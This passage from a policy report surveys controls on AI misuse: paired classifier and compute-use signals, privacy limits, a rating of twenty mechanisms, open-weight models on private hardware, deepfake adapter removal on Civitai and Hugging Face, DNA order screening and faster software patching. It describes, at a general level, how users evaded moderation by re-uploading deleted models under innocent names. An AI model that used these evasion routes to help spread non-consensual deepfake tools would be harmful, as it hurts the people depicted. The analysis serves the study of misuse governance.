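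Goemans and colleagues therefore see more promise in combining signals. When a cloud platform serves the model itself, it could run an automatic classifier for a narrow kind of misuse, such as work on dangerous pathogens, and keep logs only when the classifier found strong signs of it. If the customer's inference use also rose sharply, the provider might be justified in inspecting those logs, unless the customer was verified and the activity fitted its known business.

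Requiring a second signal can greatly reduce the number of innocent customers flagged, though it also misses more attackers. Suppose a provider has a million customers, of whom 100 are planning an attack, and its classifier flags 90% of the attackers and 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 90 attackers and about 1,000 innocent customers. If half of the flagged attackers but only 2% of the flagged innocent customers also show a jump in computing use, requiring both signals would leave 45 attackers and 20 innocent customers, a list that the provider's staff could investigate.

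The 2% figure is doubtful because innocent customers who set off a classifier for hacking are likely to be security testers, who run heavy jobs too. If half of them also showed a jump, 500 would remain on the list with the 45 attackers. The provider would then need to know which customers are genuine security companies, so the method depends on good identity checks after all.

### The privacy objection

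Checking the content of requests is much more intrusive than counting chips in a training run. Ansari compares it to surveillance of communications rather than to financial reporting, and considers it unresolved whether privacy laws such as the EU's would allow as much monitoring as effective enforcement needs. Even identity checks are incompatible with privacy and other rules, according to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank cited by Goemans and colleagues.

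Customers who rent bare chips have the strongest claim to privacy, and the provider is least able to see what they are running. Monitoring their work without exposing it would require advances in confidential computing, in which an isolated part of the hardware processes data that the provider can't read. Goemans and colleagues question whether monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable even with such methods.

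Checks would answer part of the objection if they applied only after a specific warning, kept little data and went no further than the suspected offence. But the classifier still has to process everyone's requests to find the few that matter. It is also unclear which government decides, because a customer in one country may use a company from a second, whose data centre is in a third. Yet many countries have no leading developers to regulate, so rules on the use of models may be the only effective ones available to them.

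### Ansari's survey of twenty mechanisms

Ansari's September 2026 survey is the broadest attempt to determine which of these controls could work now. It covers six mechanisms that record what a model or customer does, seven that help others verify those records, and seven that restrict use.

| Rating | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider already has the underlying technology in production | 15 |
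| Near-term | The technology exists but needs two to three years of integration or expansion | 2 |
| Requires R&D | Key parts are missing and may take five to ten years | 2 |
| Speculative | Only an academic idea so far | 1 |

The fifteen mechanisms include token records, account checks, rate limits and suspension. Sealed hardware that can certify which model it ran is rated near-term, because cloud companies sell it but don't offer it with their model services. A mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular answer requires more research, because generating one for a leading model takes far too much computation. The speculative mechanism is measuring the energy each request uses.

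"Currently deployable" means that companies have the technology, whether or not a regulator could rely on it. Reports of capability tests qualify, although none of the hosts gives outsiders a way to confirm that a report is genuine. OpenAI had also scheduled its testing platform to close on 30 November 2026.

The ratings are one author's judgements, based mainly on research papers and companies' documentation. A second person rated seven of the twenty mechanisms, chosen at random, and agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. This result is reassuring about the scale, but the sample is too small to support much confidence in any one rating.

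Ansari also judged how each mechanism would fare against people with different resources and roles. The table shows how many of the twenty mechanisms Ansari rated adequate.

| Resources | Against a user of a hosted model | Against an operator who runs the model |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 | 9 |
| Medium | 6 | 2 |
| High, such as a state's | 3 | 0 |

Most controls rely on the operator being honest. A state can run a model on its own machines, where no outside company keeps records, filters output or closes accounts. Ansari rates seventeen mechanisms inadequate against such an operator and three partly effective. One of the three is rate limiting, because Ansari reasons that an operator who wants commercial scale must still go through a platform. A state with a few important targets doesn't need commercial scale, so even that rating seems too high.

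The survey supports requiring hosts to use controls they already have. Those controls would hinder amateurs and some moderately capable attackers, but the survey gives no reason to expect the controls to stop a government.

### Open weights on private hardware

When someone runs an open-weight model on private hardware, there is no host or cloud provider to record tokens, check identity, screen prompts or withdraw access. Ansari concludes that the only technical controls left are on the chips.

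Those controls affect large operations more than small ones. The model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, nearly six times the memory of a powerful consumer graphics card, but a private user can combine several cards, compress the model or choose a smaller one. In clearbluejar's search for software flaws, each open-weight model ran on a single consumer card. Chip export limits can reduce how many copies of a model a hostile state runs, but they can't stop someone with a gaming computer from running a single copy.

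Ord argues that heavy inference makes open weights somewhat less important. If a model needs 100 times the usual computation to perform well, every answer is expensive even for someone who downloads the weights for free. A thief who steals a closed model's weights would have to pay the same running costs. This is a good argument about competitors who want to serve millions of customers. Ord makes an exception for misuse that needs only a few excellent answers, where the cost is small.

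How much this matters depends on what open-weight models can do. In late 2026 the best of them are months behind the leading closed models. AISI put the gap in hacking at four to seven months. In December, Amazon's new open-weight model, Ergo, passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test, compared with 85% for Claude Opus 5.5, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). The gap can be wider for some skills, such as writing exploits.

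A host's controls therefore limit access to a new capability only for a time. If the gap stays near its recent size, within a year people will be able to run much of what hosts restrict today on their own machines. That estimate could be too short or too long, and the companies that publish the strongest open-weight models could stop publishing them.

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China's draft export controls, published in October, cover 23 AI technologies. They would apply to deploying a restricted model abroad, but not to foreign customers who use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The distinction makes sense if the aim is control, because a company that keeps a model on its own servers can still refuse a customer. The draft exempts technology that is already public, so it would not affect the weights people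 already have. It would also give open-source exports a simplified licence.

### Sites that share adapters and tools

Most people who use adapters download them from sharing sites, whose operators can see each adapter's name, description and example images. Hawkins and colleagues showed how many deepfake adapters one such site, Civitai, had accumulated by the end of 2024. Events there in 2025 are the best available evidence on whether removing adapters works.

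In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight sites for image models that their makers advertised for harmful purposes. They found 23,947, about 95% of them LoRA adapters. "Harmful" means that at least one site's rules prohibit or restrict the purpose, so the total includes legal pornography and copyrighted characters as well as 935 models of real people. The total also counts versions and copies separately. But because the search relied on keywords, it will have missed models with innocent descriptions.

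Civitai tightened its content rules on 23 April 2025. The next day, a large number of its harmful models appeared on an archive site that has no published content rules. New harmful uploads to Civitai barely fell, from 451 in April to 446 in May, so the new rules didn't drive uploaders away immediately. That comparison covers only two months and includes all kinds of harmful models, so it is a poor guide to the long-term effect.

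Pressure from payment companies had a more visible effect. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that Civitai had to stop taking credit cards in May 2025 after its payment processor withdrew. The same month, Civitai banned models of real people, citing both new laws and payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. In July another site, Tensor.Art, restricted pornographic and celebrity models, and 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* described creators as running out of easy places to host them.

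Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. By July, users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, a much larger site for sharing AI models, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The reporter traced the copies with data from Wagner and Cetinic (2025), who had studied more than 230,000 models on Civitai. Their data included each deleted file's hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that can be used to identify it.

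About a tenth of the deleted models had reappeared on one site within roughly two months, and the true share was probably higher, since volunteers were still uploading and others had private copies. But the copies were harder to find. They had names such as "Test model", and a search of Hugging Face for a celebrity's name wouldn't show them. Deletion seems to have hindered casual users without stopping people who knew where to ask.

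Wang and colleagues found the same persistence a year later. Civitai had hosted and then removed 997 (12%) of the 8,318 harmful models they identified on the archive site. The archive mainly links to files on other sites. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of these files to Hugging Face, where 424 accounts had uploaded them. Hugging Face could therefore remove much of this material by acting against those accounts.

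It hasn't always done so. *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that when Transformer sent the company a list of adapters in July 2025, the company removed some but left the main uploaders' accounts open. Wang and colleagues recommend that sites share the hashes of models they have banned, so that each can block copies automatically. This would catch exact copies under any name, but not altered files.

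Hugging Face also runs models for visitors in small web applications called Spaces. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) found that 73% of the requests it monitored were sexual, and that 83% of those were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Only 3% of the Spaces it audited showed evidence of moderation. Moon (2026) reports in *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* that most of the tools the investigators tested would produce such images. A site that runs the model can screen every request, so it has less excuse for failing to moderate than one that only stores files.

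Other businesses could act too. Two companies offer paid interfaces to 3,930 of the models that Wang and colleagues identified, so customers need no hardware of their own. Many makers sell images or custom adapters through subscription and donation sites. One network of 668 models advertised a service that had completed 914 commissions through an ordinary online form and a shared document. The companies behind these sites and tools can cut off the income even when they can't delete the models. Since 2 December, the EU's ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual content has given authorities there a stronger basis for acting against hosted tools. It is less clear whether the ban covers an adapter file on its own.

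All this evidence concerns image adapters, many of which advertise their purpose. Hacking scaffolds and skills are a harder case, because attackers and the defenders who repair software use the same ones. If a code-sharing site removed every scaffold that can find software flaws, it would also take them away from defenders, and attackers who already had copies would keep them.

### Restricted data

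When an addition depends on material that is hard to get, the holder of that material has more control than anyone in the AI industry. A government agency decides who can read its files on undisclosed software flaws. A laboratory can let approved researchers search its pathogen data on the laboratory's machines instead of sending them copies, much as a host sells access to a model without sharing the weights.

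The holder can see who opened a file but usually not what they did with it. A host can record some of this use. All four hosts in Ansari's survey can record which documents a retrieval system gave to a model, but none protects these records against tampering. If an approved user takes a copy away and gives it to a private model, neither the holder nor a host will see what happens next.

Access rules work best for unpublished data that only a few organisations hold. They are useless for textbooks and research papers, which contain most of what retrieval adds. They also do nothing when whoever holds the data is assembling the dangerous system, as a state might.

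### DNA orders

A person who has used a model to plan a biological attack still has to make or obtain the organism. Laboratories commonly order synthetic DNA from specialist companies, which can compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Both checks work the same way whether the customer used a hosted model, a private one or no AI, so the company doesn't need to know about any adapter, documents or token budget.

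Goemans and colleagues cite the US government's AI Action Plan, which requires federally funded researchers to use suppliers that screen synthetic DNA orders well. Suppliers that don't would lose those customers, but the requirement doesn't cover private buyers. Screening can also miss sequences not yet recognised as dangerous, and it doesn't stop attacks that need no synthetic DNA. Still, it is one of the few controls that people can't bypass simply by running a downloaded model somewhere else.

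### Faster repair of software

Repairing software protects against attackers whom no host or cloud provider can see. Once a developer has fixed a flaw and users have installed the update, a better scaffold or a longer run no longer helps anyone exploit that flaw.

The dangerous period is between the release of a repair, which attackers can study, and its installation. For a flaw that nobody was exploiting before, it lasts roughly

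exposure = time to install the update − time to write an exploit.

Suppose a company takes 20 days to install updates. If attackers need 30 days to write an exploit, the company is never exposed. If a model reduces that to one day, the company is exposed for 19 days. Restricting the strongest models delays that reduction, while installing updates within a day removes the exposure regardless of which model the attacker has.

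Models can help find and repair flaws, as they did at Mozilla, but people still have to review the changes, and many organisations are slow to install them. Most software has far fewer maintainers than Firefox, and some old devices never receive updates. Governments and companies could use the months before a capability spreads to pay for repairs.

Goemans and colleagues place DNA screening under societal resilience, which covers measures that help a society withstand harm and recover from it. They present these measures as a complement to other controls, partly because those controls may fail or take years to develop. Faster repair also adds to resilience. AISI's programme on societal resilience also studies less familiar dangers, such as financial instability caused by large numbers of agents.

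### Which controls reach which additions

How far a control reaches depends on the kind of addition and where the model runs. Company-based regulation could require a large developer or host to use the controls in the second column, but it would do little about the last column.

| Addition | Model runs on a host's servers | Open-weight model on rented chips | Open-weight model on private hardware |
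|---|---|---|---|
| More computation per answer | Token records, rate and spending limits, suspension | Identity checks, chip-hour totals | Chip export controls, for large operations only |
| Tools, scaffolds and skills | Limits on tools the host runs, screening of requests | Removal from code-sharing sites, before download | Removal from code-sharing sites, before download |
| Public documents | Screening of prompts, retrieval records | Almost none without confidential computing | None |
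| Restricted data | The holder's access rules, screening of prompts | The holder's access rules | The holder's access rules, until a copy leaks |
| Adapters | The host's choice of which to load, separate output filters | Removal from sharing sites, payment pressure | Removal from sharing sites and payment pressure, before download |
| Any of these, used for a biological attack | Screening of DNA orders | Screening of DNA orders | Screening of DNA orders |
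| Any of these, used for hacking | Faster repair of software | Faster repair of software | Faster repair of software |
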